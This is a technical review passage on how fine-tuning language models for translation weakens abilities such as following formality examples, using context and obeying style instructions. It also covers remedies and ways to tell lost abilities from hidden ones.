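Stap and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Amsterdam, tested a wider range of abilities and larger models. They fine-tuned LLaMA models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion. Their first training set was 89,000 human translations of news between English and German, Russian or Chinese. A second set, for the smaller LLaMA models, had up to 1.4 million sentence pairs from the web. They updated all the weights in every model except the largest, which they trained with a memory-saving version of LoRA.

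The researchers saved copies of each model during fine-tuning to see how its abilities changed. General translation improved, as expected. LLaMA-7B's COMET score for English to German rose from 0.816 to 0.831 with the news data and to 0.856 with the web data.

The ability to control formality was among those that declined. German has an informal and a formal word for "you", *du* and *Sie*, and a company usually wants its translators to stick to one. Stap and colleagues took 600 English sentences with both formal and informal German translations. They put five examples in the prompt to show the desired style, which worked better than asking for it in an instruction.

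Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B followed informal examples with an accuracy of 0.982. After 18,000 training pairs, accuracy had fallen to 0.862, which raised the error rate from roughly one in 55 to one in seven. Its general German-to-English score rose over the same period and kept rising until about 36,000 pairs.

Accuracy fell more for informal German than for formal German in this experiment, and Stap and colleagues suggest that the formal style of news was responsible. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a later run on web text accuracy fell more for formal German, by up to 0.198 against 0.11 for informal. The web text may have favoured the informal style, or the model may have become less responsive to examples of either kind.

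*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that COMET scores on the formality sentences stayed roughly constant while accuracy fell. Replacing *Sie* with *du* changes only a word or two and keeps the meaning, but a client who asked for formal German would notice immediately.

Stap and colleagues tested technical translation on medical, legal and COVID-19 texts. Each prompt contained the five sentence pairs most similar to the sentence being translated, found by comparing sentence vectors. In most cases, scores started to fall within the first 18,000 training pairs. On COVID-19 text translated from English to Russian, LLaMA-7B's five-shot score fell from 0.8308 to 0.8234.

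Another test included no solved examples but still required the model to use information from elsewhere in its prompt. Each passage was about ten sentences long and contained a pronoun whose translation depended on an earlier sentence. The German word for suitcase is masculine, for example, so *er* may mean "it" or "he" depending on what came before. Falcon-40B's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85 after fine-tuning on 18,000 pairs. The training prompts were laid out for one sentence at a time, so the model got little practice using earlier sentences.

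Longer training generally made these losses worse. Stap and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.

| Ability | Correlation with amount of news data | Correlation with amount of web data |
|---|---|---|
| Following formal or informal examples | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Technical translation with five examples (COMET) | −0.27 | −0.33 |
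| Using context in a long passage | −0.55 | −0.49 |

All six results were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the tests probably overstate the evidence because many of the data points are successive copies of the same model and so are not independent. A correlation also does not measure the size of a loss. The decline on technical text was slower with web data than with news, probably because the web data covered more subjects.

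Idiom translation was the exception among the skills that general translation scores tend to miss, because fine-tuning did not damage it. Stap and colleagues had professional translators produce a new test set of idioms in context, and tested LLaMA-65B on it. As fine-tuning went on, the model's translations of the idioms became less literal or stayed about the same. The researchers think the base model was not very good at idioms, so it had more to gain than to lose.

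### Mixing in ordinary text

Alves and colleagues restored one ability by including examples of it in training. Stap and colleagues wanted to protect many abilities without special data for each, so they mixed translation pairs with monolingual text (ordinary text in one language). They used news commentary and kept each paragraph whole, which made it resemble pretraining text.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a mix of 89,000 sentence pairs and 89,000 pieces of monolingual text. For comparison, they trained one copy on the 89,000 pairs alone and another on 178,000 pairs. The larger set of pairs has as many training items as the mix, so any advantage of the mix over it can't come from the number of items.

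The base model's general COMET score, averaged over six directions, was 0.7903. Training on sentence pairs alone raised it to 0.8093 with the smaller set and 0.8145 with the larger one. Training on a mix of pairs and monolingual text raised it to 0.8182, so the monolingual text improved general translation more than the same number of additional pairs did. It also protected most of the model's other abilities.

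| Change from the base model | Translation pairs only | 1:1 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, formal German | up to −0.198 | −0.025 |
| Accuracy, informal German | up to −0.11 | −0.007 |
| Context accuracy, German to English | up to −0.073 | +0.021 |
| Context accuracy, Russian to English | up to −0.075 | −0.035 |
| Five-shot COMET, COVID-19 text, English to Chinese | −0.022 | +0.0089 |

The formality results are the most convincing, because the losses without the mix were large and the measure is direct. The Chinese result is harder to interpret because the higher five-shot score might come from better Chinese, with no change in how well the model used its examples. LLaMA had seen very little Chinese in pretraining, and Stap and colleagues think further training on monolingual text improved its ability to write in languages other than English. This explanation is less likely for medical and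 legal text translated between German and English, where the mixed model did about as well as the base model.

The experiment tested the mix on only one model, the smallest LLaMA, with a fairly small training set. It doesn't show whether an equal share of monolingual text would still be enough after training on a million sentence pairs.

### How strong the evidence is

The two studies found an effect in the same direction, even though they used different training data, fine-tuning methods and ways of choosing examples. However, the technical results are less certain than they look, for several reasons.

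The losses in COMET are small. In earlier research, when two systems differed by 0.006, COMET scores matched human raters' judgments of which was better about 80% of the time. The fall from 0.8308 to 0.8234 is 0.0074, only a little more than that. The 7B model's loss of 0.015 on legal text is easier to trust, but many of the other losses, including most of those for the 13B model, are below 0.006. Alves and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations, citing the time and cost.

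COMET may also be less reliable on specialised text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that metrics trained on human ratings agreed much less with human judgement on biomedical text than on text like their training data. This weakens the evidence from the medical and COVID-19 results in particular.

A more basic problem is that COMET does not count correct terms, and a wrong term may barely change its score. Fine-tuning could therefore have damaged terminology far more or far less than these scores suggest. Stap considered testing whether models would use custom terminology from a prompt but decided against it, partly for lack of suitable test sets and metrics.

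BLEU is more sensitive to wording than COMET, and the two scores do not always move together. When Alves and colleagues gave their fine-tuned 13B model examples for translating COVID-19 text from English to French, BLEU rose from 34.2 to 36.5 while COMET slipped from 0.796 to 0.794. The examples apparently still drew the model towards the reference wording. On legal text, the 7B model's BLEU and COMET scores both fell, so the damage there does not depend on the choice of metric.

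Alves and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model's few-shot score with its own zero-shot score, while Stap and colleagues compared it with the base model's few-shot score. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. On general text, the fine-tuned 7B model did slightly worse with examples than without, but in eight of the ten translation directions it still did better with examples than the base model did.

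Measuring how fine-tuning changes the benefit of examples requires scores for the base and fine-tuned models, each with and without examples. Neither study reports all four for specialised text. Alves and colleagues report no scores for the base model, so it might have translated better or worse than the fine-tuned model when given the same examples. Stap and colleagues report no scores without examples. Their fine-tuned model scored 0.8234 on COVID-19 text with five examples, but if it would have scored 0.81 without any, the examples were still helping. Whether a model counts as having lost the ability therefore depends on which scores are compared.

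Most of these difficulties do not affect the evidence on formality, because the losses were large and the test directly measured how often the model followed its examples.

### Fine-tuning on several fields at once

If general training makes examples less useful, a firm might try training on the specialised fields themselves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Multi-Domain Translation*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B this way, using LoRA. For German and English, they trained on 10,000 sentence pairs from each of four fields: medicine, law, computing and film subtitles. They used a similar set for Chinese and English, and tested the models on 47 test sets in all, most from other fields or sources.

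Fine-tuning helped mostly in the fields covered by the training data. German-to-English BLEU rose from 33.3 to 40.2 in those fields, but only from 34.3 to 35.4 in others. Chinese-to-English BLEU fell from 23.3 to 21.4 outside the training fields. With more passes through the data, scores in unfamiliar fields improved slightly at first and then dropped sharply.

Hu and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned model one example with each sentence to translate, choosing the training pair that shared the most distinctive words with that sentence. This did not help overall. Average BLEU went from 28.10 to 28.07 and COMET from 0.821 to 0.818. They suggest that fine-tuning had weakened in-context learning, as Alves and colleagues had found.

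The paper's figures make this less certain, because the base model did not benefit from the retrieved example either. Replacing its usual five examples with the single retrieved one left average BLEU at 26.6 and lowered COMET from 0.814 to 0.806. The method may not have suited these test sets, many of which had no close match in the training data. In the training fields, where good matches were more likely, the example raised the fine-tuned model's BLEU score in all four directions, including from 40.2 to 41.6 for German to English. So the model could still borrow wording from its prompt, at least when the example came from one of those fields.

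As a remedy, the researchers trained the model to write a short hint about a sentence's field and style, and to translate with such a hint in the prompt. At test time, the model wrote its own hint before translating. For German-to-English translation in unfamiliar fields, BLEU rose from 35.4 to 37.0. With hints written by the researchers, it rose to 37.7.

Randomly chosen hints still gave a score of 36.5, even though most of them described the wrong field, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on an accurate hint. Hu and colleagues say that varied hints also keep the model from overfitting to a single prompt format, which could explain why even wrong ones helped.

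### Newer models and written instructions

Base LLaMA models are now old, and most people start from an instruction-tuned model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models have the same problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million translation examples between Spanish and English. They then gave it written instructions, with no solved examples, to produce formal or informal translations, masculine or feminine forms, and longer or shorter versions.

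Fine-tuning improved general translation slightly, from 0.860 to 0.870 on COMET, but the average score for following translation instructions fell from 71.1 to 32.3 out of 100. When asked for a formal Spanish translation of "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?", the original model used the formal *usted*, while the fine-tuned one used the informal *contigo* and *tu*. The fine-tuned model got formality right 56.1% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

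Scholz and colleagues tried eleven ways of limiting the damage, first on a smaller model. The best at protecting general abilities was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ estimates how much the model's predictions on a reference set of general tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages changes to important weights but leaves unimportant ones free to change.

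| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | COMET | General abilities | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Translation pairs only | 0.870 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| The same pairs, with LoRA | 0.869 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| The same pairs, with elastic weight consolidation | 0.870 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Pairs plus general instruction data | 0.869 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Pairs plus 800 general and 1,600 formality and gender examples | 0.870 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
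| The same mix, with the formality and gender requests worded differently from the test | 0.870 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

LoRA and elastic weight consolidation both preserved mathematics, coding and other general skills to some extent, but neither did much to preserve the ability to follow translation instructions, such as those about formality. Scholz and colleagues suggest that, because formality is part of translating, training on translation pairs keeps changing the weights that control it and is less likely to change the weights used for mathematics. They did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this remains a hypothesis.

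Adding 1,600 formality and gender examples to a million training translations nearly restored the original score. But the benefit disappeared when the requests in training were worded differently from those in the test. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wordings rather than keeping a general ability to follow requests about style.

These results confirm that COMET scores can improve despite a serious loss of control, and they extend the finding to a newer kind of model. They do not show that the model became worse at using examples, since Scholz and colleagues tested only written instructions. The model might have gone back to *usted* if the prompt had contained five formal translations. The results also do not refute Stap and colleagues' remedy, because the general data in these runs consisted of instructions and answers, not monolingual documents, and there was far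 more translation data.

Comparisons between finished models support the same conclusion. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate while following rules about details such as glossary terms and date formats, and had another model grade their compliance from 1 to 6. Gemma 2, a general model with nine billion weights, scored 5.07. Two specialised translation models, ALMA-R and GemmaX, scored 1.71 and 1.52. Their low scores were unavoidable because they could translate only after the researchers removed the rules from the prompt. Even then, they often stopped after the first or second paragraph of a longer text.

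Tower-v2, an earlier specialised model with 70 billion weights, scored 3.14. Its successor, Tower+ 72B, scored 5.55 and translated about as well. Only about 22% of the successor's instruction-tuning data was for translation, and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and question answering. Tower+ 72B also had a different base model and more training stages, so the broader data may account for only part of the higher score.

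Developers have since started training directly for this kind of control. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a translation model with 14 billion weights whose fine-tuning data included requests about formality, glossaries, document structure and style. On the 2026 test sets, a grading model scored it 4.49 out of 5 for following such instructions and 4.71 for translation quality.

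## Telling a lost ability from one that is hidden or no longer needed

In the translation experiments, fine-tuned models gained little from examples in the prompt, and some did worse with them. There are several possible explanations. A model may no longer need the examples because it already learned what they show during training. It may have become worse at using them. It may give the right answer in a format that the scoring software counts as wrong. Or it may still have the ability, but the prompt no longer triggers it.

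If a model no longer needs examples, there is nothing to repair. If a formatting problem is hiding the ability, a few lines of code may be enough to fix it, but if the ability is lost, the model may have to be trained again.

### What four scores can settle

The table shows invented results for a base model and two fine-tuned versions of it. Each score is the percentage of a client's required terms that the model used.

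| Model | No examples | Five examples | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned A | 82 | 84 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned B | 52 | 54 | 2 |

Examples add only two points to the score of either fine-tuned model. But A scores higher than the base model with or without examples, and its gain from examples shrank because its zero-shot score rose. B scores 26 points lower than the base model when both are given the same five examples.

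These scores don't show whether A still uses its examples or relies entirely on its training. To find out, we would need examples with content it cannot have learned in training, such as a product name the client made up last week.

For B, the next step is to score content and format separately. The two scores can differ greatly. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight language models with compression, random noise and other methods. In one test, the models had to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors broke this format, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer.

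If B's answers are also wrong in content, its ability to use examples may be lost or only hidden. Brief retraining can help distinguish the two, because a hidden ability should return quickly.

### Swapping the labels

A more direct way to test whether a model uses its examples is to run the same prompt twice, once with the correct labels (a matched prompt) and once with the labels permuted (a mismatched prompt). Here is an invented case with two labels:

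| Text | Matched prompt | Mismatched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | foo | bar |
| We had a lovely evening. | bar | foo |
| The waiter was rude. (new text) | correct answer: foo | correct answer: still foo |

The behavioural measure is accuracy with matched examples minus accuracy with mismatched ones. It is zero if the model ignores which label goes with which text. If the model follows the examples, it will tend to answer "bar" in the mismatched case, and its accuracy will fall below 50%. Both prompts show the same texts, labels and layout, so merely learning the output format does not raise the measure.

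The labels should be arbitrary, because a model can often assign labels such as "positive" and "negative" correctly without learning anything from the examples. That is why random labels reduced performance so little in the tests by Min and colleagues. Reversed natural labels are also unsuitable, because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining, and the test then measures whether the examples or the pretraining has the stronger effect. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that models with 1 to 12 billion weights never learned to classify correctly by reversed meanings.

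The choice of labels can affect whether fine-tuning appears to weaken in-context learning. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compares Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. When the natural labels in the examples were reversed, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, which means it was often following the reversed ones. Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall below chance. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels, but also more reliant on the usual meanings of words.

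Models can attach some meaning even to arbitrary symbols. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that models tended to associate "0" with negative texts. The researchers therefore assigned the symbols to the classes at random for each prompt, so that over many prompts such a bias would help about as often as it hurt.

### Llama 2 before and after instruction tuning

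In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) used this test on the base model Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 480 classification problems, each with two arbitrary labels, and compared only the probabilities of those labels, so format errors could not affect the result.

When the labels were A and B, the base model's accuracy was 0.669 with matched examples, 0.363 with swapped labels and 0.492 with no examples. The gap between matched and swapped was 0.306. Since the model had to choose one of two labels, an accuracy of 0.363 means that it gave the answer implied by the swapped examples 63.7% of the time, so it followed its examples about two times in three whether or not the labels were swapped. The gap was about the same with "foo" and "bar" (0.304) but much larger with X and Y (0.537), so gaps are comparable only between tests that use the same labels.

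He and Hu then trained the model for 5,000 steps on a broad mix of instructions. They trained one copy in full, one with its attention weights frozen, and one with its feed-forward layers frozen. (These layers process each position separately, between the attention operations.)

| Model | Matched | Swapped | No examples | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.669 | 0.363 | 0.492 | 0.306 (0.231 to 0.379) |
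| Attention frozen | 0.663 | 0.360 | 0.492 | 0.302 (0.235 to 0.371) |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 0.656 | 0.381 | 0.492 | 0.275 (0.206 to 0.346) |
| All weights trained | 0.623 | 0.435 | 0.492 | 0.188 (0.115 to 0.260) |

Training all the weights reduced the gap by more than a third. The model still needed its examples, because only they showed which label stood for which class, and its accuracy without them stayed at 0.492. The smaller gap therefore means that the model made less use of its examples on this task than before.

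The intervals for the base model and the fully trained one overlap slightly, between 0.231 and 0.260, but the difference could still be real. A better check is an interval for the difference, which He and Hu do not report. If we treat the two results as independent, their intervals imply a fall of 0.118, with a 95% interval of about 0.014 to 0.222. The fall is probably real, but it could be small. The same calculation for the fully trained model and the one with frozen attention gives a difference of 0.114, with an interval of about 0.015 to 0.213.

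These intervals reflect only the choice of test problems. Another training run could give a different gap, since runs can vary a lot. In a related experiment, He and Hu trained three models with the same settings but different random seeds, and the models' accuracy on 240 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 0.313 to 0.429. The results suggest that freezing attention protects the use of examples, but establishing this would take several runs of each kind.

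### Attention as a substitute for behaviour

Some researchers look at a model's attention instead of its answers, because attention is easy to record and training can optimise it directly. If attention changes when the example labels change, the model seems to be responding to its examples. He and Hu tested what happens when training maximises this change in attention.

For each attention head in layers 8 to 16, they recorded how much weight the last position in the prompt gave to every token. Let p be this list of weights for the matched prompt and q the list for the mismatched one. Their measure is the distance between p and q, averaged over heads, layers and prompts:

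‖p − q‖ = √Σᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The distance has a ceiling. Expanding its square gives

‖p − q‖² = Σᵢpᵢ² + Σᵢqᵢ² − 2Σᵢpᵢqᵢ

The weights in each list lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Squaring them cannot make them larger, so each of the first two sums is at most 1. The last sum cannot be negative, so the squared distance is at most 2 and the distance is at most √2, or about 1.414. A head reaches this maximum only if it puts all its weight on one token in the matched prompt and all of it on a different token in the mismatched prompt. If it divided its weight equally between two tokens in one prompt and two different tokens in the other, the distance would be 1.

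In the stress test, He and Hu trained all the weights on the same instructions, but subtracted 0.05 times the attention measure from the loss to reward a larger value. After finding that an early run had used the same prompts for training and measurement, they used separate ones. The measure rose from 0.516 in the base model to 1.413.

After the stress test, attention was much sharper but less useful. The average weight on a head's most-attended token rose from 0.18 to 0.94, but the share of those tokens that were labels fell from 58% in the base model to 26%. The rest were mostly punctuation, formatting or ordinary words from the examples. A head could reach the ceiling by attending to one line break in the matched prompt and a different one in the mismatched prompt, even if neither carried information about the answer.

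General ability declined, with accuracy on MMLU falling from 0.371 at step 100 to 0.279. Guessing would give 0.25. On a harder question-answering test, the gap between matched and mismatched prompts ended at −0.010.

The question-answering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap was also close to zero in the other trained models: 0.035 after ordinary training and 0.025 with attention frozen. He and Hu report no gap on this test for the base model, which may never have been able to learn the task from examples. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that correct labels make little difference on tasks that a model can barely do. On the easier test with arbitrary labels, the stress-tested model had the largest gap, 0.352. So nearly tripling the attention measure neither destroyed the model's ability to use examples nor improved it by a comparable amount.

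The ordinary training runs, which did not use the extra reward, also cast doubt on the attention measure. When He and Hu trained all the weights, the measure barely changed, from 0.516 to 0.500, although the behavioural gap fell by more than a third. When they froze attention, the measure was slightly lower, at 0.492, but the gap was almost unchanged. He and Hu still consider the measure informative for models that were not trained to maximise it, but in their own experiment it would have missed the clearest loss that the behavioural test found.

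Attention weights leave out the value and output matrices, so they don't fully measure what each token contributes. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a token with a high attention weight may still contribute little, or may contribute in the opposite direction to the head's overall output.

This is part of an older debate about whether attention can explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this did not make attention useless as evidence, and proposed tests for when it can serve as an explanation.

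### Keeping attention close to the original

As a remedy, He and Hu propose AnchorTune. They recorded the base model's attention weights on a fixed set of 500 prompts with correct labels, then during fine-tuning added a penalty proportional to the distance between the new attention weights and the recorded ones. The penalty is zero when attention has not changed, so it does not push the heads to concentrate on single tokens.

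With AnchorTune, accuracy on MMLU averaged 0.370 over three runs, far above the 0.279 of the stress test. But ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty had ended at 0.375, so AnchorTune avoided damage that only the stress test had caused. Using attention as the anchor may not matter much either. When He and Hu penalised changes only in the output head, the final matrix that turns vectors into token scores, accuracy was also 0.375.

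The question-answering gap stayed near zero with AnchorTune, averaging −0.012. He and Hu did not run the arbitrary-label test on any anchored model, so it is unclear whether anchoring would have prevented the fall from 0.306 to 0.188.

They also tried rewarding changes in attention mainly when correct examples made the right answer more probable than mismatched ones did. This worked poorly at the setting they chose. The attention measure still reached 1.397, and MMLU accuracy fell to 0.283.

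### Correcting scores for guessing

The fall on MMLU from 0.371 to 0.279 looks like a loss of about a quarter. However, guessing accounts for 0.25 of both scores. If a is the new accuracy, a₀ the original accuracy and c the accuracy expected from guessing, the share of the original ability that remains is

(a − c) / (a₀ − c) = (0.279 − 0.25) / (0.371 − 0.25) ≈ 0.24

The model had therefore lost about three quarters of its above-chance performance. The remainder was too small to distinguish from guessing with only 240 questions.

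This correction is essential for working out which abilities suffer most, because guessing raises scores more on some tests than on others. In one published comparison that Wang and Bagci rechecked, Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with written answers, and 20.3 points on MMLU when prompts were longer. Guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K, and after correction the loss was larger on MMLU, at 70% compared with 48% on GSM8K. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings, and in nine of them the reported difference shrank, disappeared or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same answer format. Most of these studies concerned compression or other damage, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning.

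Guessing also distorts counts of forgotten items. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. If it takes the test twice, 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 7.5%, of its answers will change from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of such changes from their counts. Their formula would remove only 3 of these 7.5 points, because it multiplies the share of lucky guesses (10%) by the error rate on all questions (30%) instead of the error rate on guessed questions (75%).

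### Retraining as a test for hidden abilities

A loss that remains after this correction may still be temporary or reversible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

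To check whether the old facts were gone, researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

The result of such a test can depend on when it is done. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but for a while it could still use French text in its context to predict English. When they put French back into the training data during this period, the model recovered the language at once. Later, its internal representations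 of French deteriorated, and relearning the language became much harder.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on new facts and saw its recall of some old facts collapse and then partly return during this training. A single accuracy score at one point in training therefore cannot show whether knowledge has been erased. Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by changing a model's activations.

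Retraining is harder to interpret for in-context learning than for factual knowledge, because training on prompts with examples might teach the general skill again instead of uncovering it. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on examples with arbitrary labels. The training data contained no reversed natural labels, but the models' accuracy at following such labels rose by 26.5 to 34 percentage points on average, to at least the level of the original PaLM models. Either this ability had survived instruction tuning, or the new training had taught it again. One way to tell would be to give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability and see whether it takes longer to learn.

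## When the model learns the output format before the task

Some fine-tuned models answer every prompt in the style of their training data, even when the prompt contains an example of a different style. This is called format specialisation, and it can bring a few-shot score close to zero within a few hundred training steps. Wang, Si and colleagues studied it mainly in mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights, in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022).

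The researchers fine-tuned the model on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a set of 2,490 pairs of short texts. The model had to answer "True" if the second text followed from the first and "False" if it did not. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 47.7% to 92.1%. They also tested it on other tasks, with one solved example in each prompt.

After 300 training steps, or nearly eight passes through the data, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of TriviaQA questions with "True" or "False", although the example in the prompt showed an ordinary answer. When the prompt asked for a German translation, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" after 500 steps. It also wrote "True" when asked to summarize an article about Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix, while the base model mistakenly wrote that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix.

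| Test, with one example in the prompt | Base model | After training on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment), accuracy | 46.43 | 73.21 |
| WiC (word meanings), accuracy | 49.69 | 50.00 |
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 17.58 | 0.15 |
| Web Questions, exact answers | 9.70 | 0.05 |
| XSum (summaries), word-pair overlap | 6.41 | 0.00 |
| WikiLingua (summaries), word-pair overlap | 4.59 | 0.00 |

The two tests whose scores didn't fall also take "True" or "False" as answers, though CB allows "Neither" too. Only CB shows a real benefit, and it has just 56 questions, of which the model got 41 right instead of 26. The model had no ability to lose on WiC, because a score of 50% is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers.

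### Why the format comes first

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned the format first because every training example shared it. To check, they made a copy of RTE with the answers shuffled among the pairs. A model can learn from this copy that the answer is always "True" or "False", but not which answer goes with which pair. They then computed the gradients on the same inputs with the real answers and with the shuffled ones, and compared the directions of the two gradients by cosine similarity.

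At the start of training, the similarity was close to 1, so the first update would have been nearly the same if the answers had been random. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. Both figures come from the last layer of mT5's decoder.

A small calculation shows why this happens. For each training example, gradient descent pushes the score of every possible next token in proportion to

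g = e − p

where p is the probability the model gives the token, and e is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Suppose the base model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each, and later gives them 0.5 each.

| Stage | Correct answer | Push on "True" | Push on "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | True | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| Start | False | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Start | Average of the two | +0.49 | +0.49 |
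| Later | True | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Later | False | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Later | Average of the two | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the average push raises the probability of both words, and shuffling the answers doesn't change it. Once the model puts all its probability on the two words, the average push is zero. The remaining push depends on which texts go with which answer, and shuffling destroys that information. By step 400 the real model had probably learned part of the task too, so many shuffled answers would have contradicted what it had learned and lowered the similarity further.

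The gradient test shows what the model learns first, but not whether this learning damages other abilities. Palit and colleagues suggest a link in their work on factual recall. A network's vectors for different questions share a component, so a training update common to all the new examples moves every question's vector in the same direction. In their simplified model, the vectors move at a speed proportional to the strength of the shared component.

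A small transformer was trained on facts about two groups of invented people. Answers for the first group came from one half of the list of possible answers, and answers for the second group came from the other half. When the model was then trained on new people with answers from the second half, its recall collapsed for the first group and barely changed for the second. This resembles the RTE result, in which trivia answers disappeared while scores improved on a test that used the same answers as the training data.

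Palit and colleagues also reversed much of the damage in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They removed the largest single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, and the model recalled most of the hidden facts again. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. They tested facts, not few-shot prompts, but researchers could use the same edit to test whether a model that answers "True" to everything can still use the examples in its prompt.

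*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialisation as an early kind of forgetting that may leave deeper knowledge intact. Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, and fine-tuned a model on text that used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but it could still interpret them in its context until it had trained for orders of magnitude longer.

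Luo and colleagues argue that the two losses build up differently. The Adam optimiser, a common form of gradient descent, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all go in the same direction, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the directions match and 1/η² when they are random. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the time before the quick change in output scaled as 1/η, and the time before the slow loss of understanding scaled as 1/η². Halving the learning rate would thus double the first time and quadruple the second.

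A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the slow loss but did not stop the quick one. So a method that protects a model's knowledge may still let it adopt the new format.

### Training a removable prompt first

Wang and colleagues address this by storing the format outside the model's own weights. Their method, ProMoT (short for "prompt tuning with model tuning"), uses a soft prompt, a set of trainable vectors placed before the vectors of the input tokens. The trainable vectors need not match any real words. Let θ₀ be the original weights, P the soft prompt, x an input and y its correct answer.

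1. Freeze the model and train only the soft prompt, here 100 vectors, for 5,000 steps. This finds the P that minimises the sum of −log P(y | P, x; θ₀) over the training data. Call the result P*.
2. Freeze P* and train the model's weights for 1,000 steps with P* still in front of every input. This minimises the sum of −log P(y | P*, x; θ) over θ, starting from θ₀.
3. Keep P* in place for the trained task and for other tasks with the same format. Remove it for everything else.

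When the second stage begins, the soft prompt already makes "True" and "False" likely. The average gradient on the two words is then close to zero, so training is less likely to build the format into the weights.

After ProMoT training on RTE, mT5 scored 17.64 on TriviaQA, almost the same as the base model's 17.58. Its RTE accuracy was 92.8%, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. It also named the right race in its summary of the Hamilton article. But its English-to-German translation still got worse. With four examples in the prompt, it scored 3.69 BLEU, compared with 8.83 for the base model.

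The soft prompt may have stored more than the output format. With the model frozen, the prompt alone reached 91.3% on RTE, only four fewer correct answers out of 277 than the full method. This left little to learn in the second stage, so the model may have kept its old abilities partly because its weights changed little.

A second experiment is more convincing on this point because the weights clearly learned something. Wang and colleagues trained mT5 to translate from English into French, then tested it on other tasks with one example in the prompt. They also tried a version of ProMoT that used LoRA instead of a soft prompt in the first stage.

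| Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT | ProMoT with LoRA first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 3.97 | 0.67 | 15.52 | 1.87 |
| English to Romanian, BLEU | 1.82 | 0.91 | 18.54 | 2.89 |
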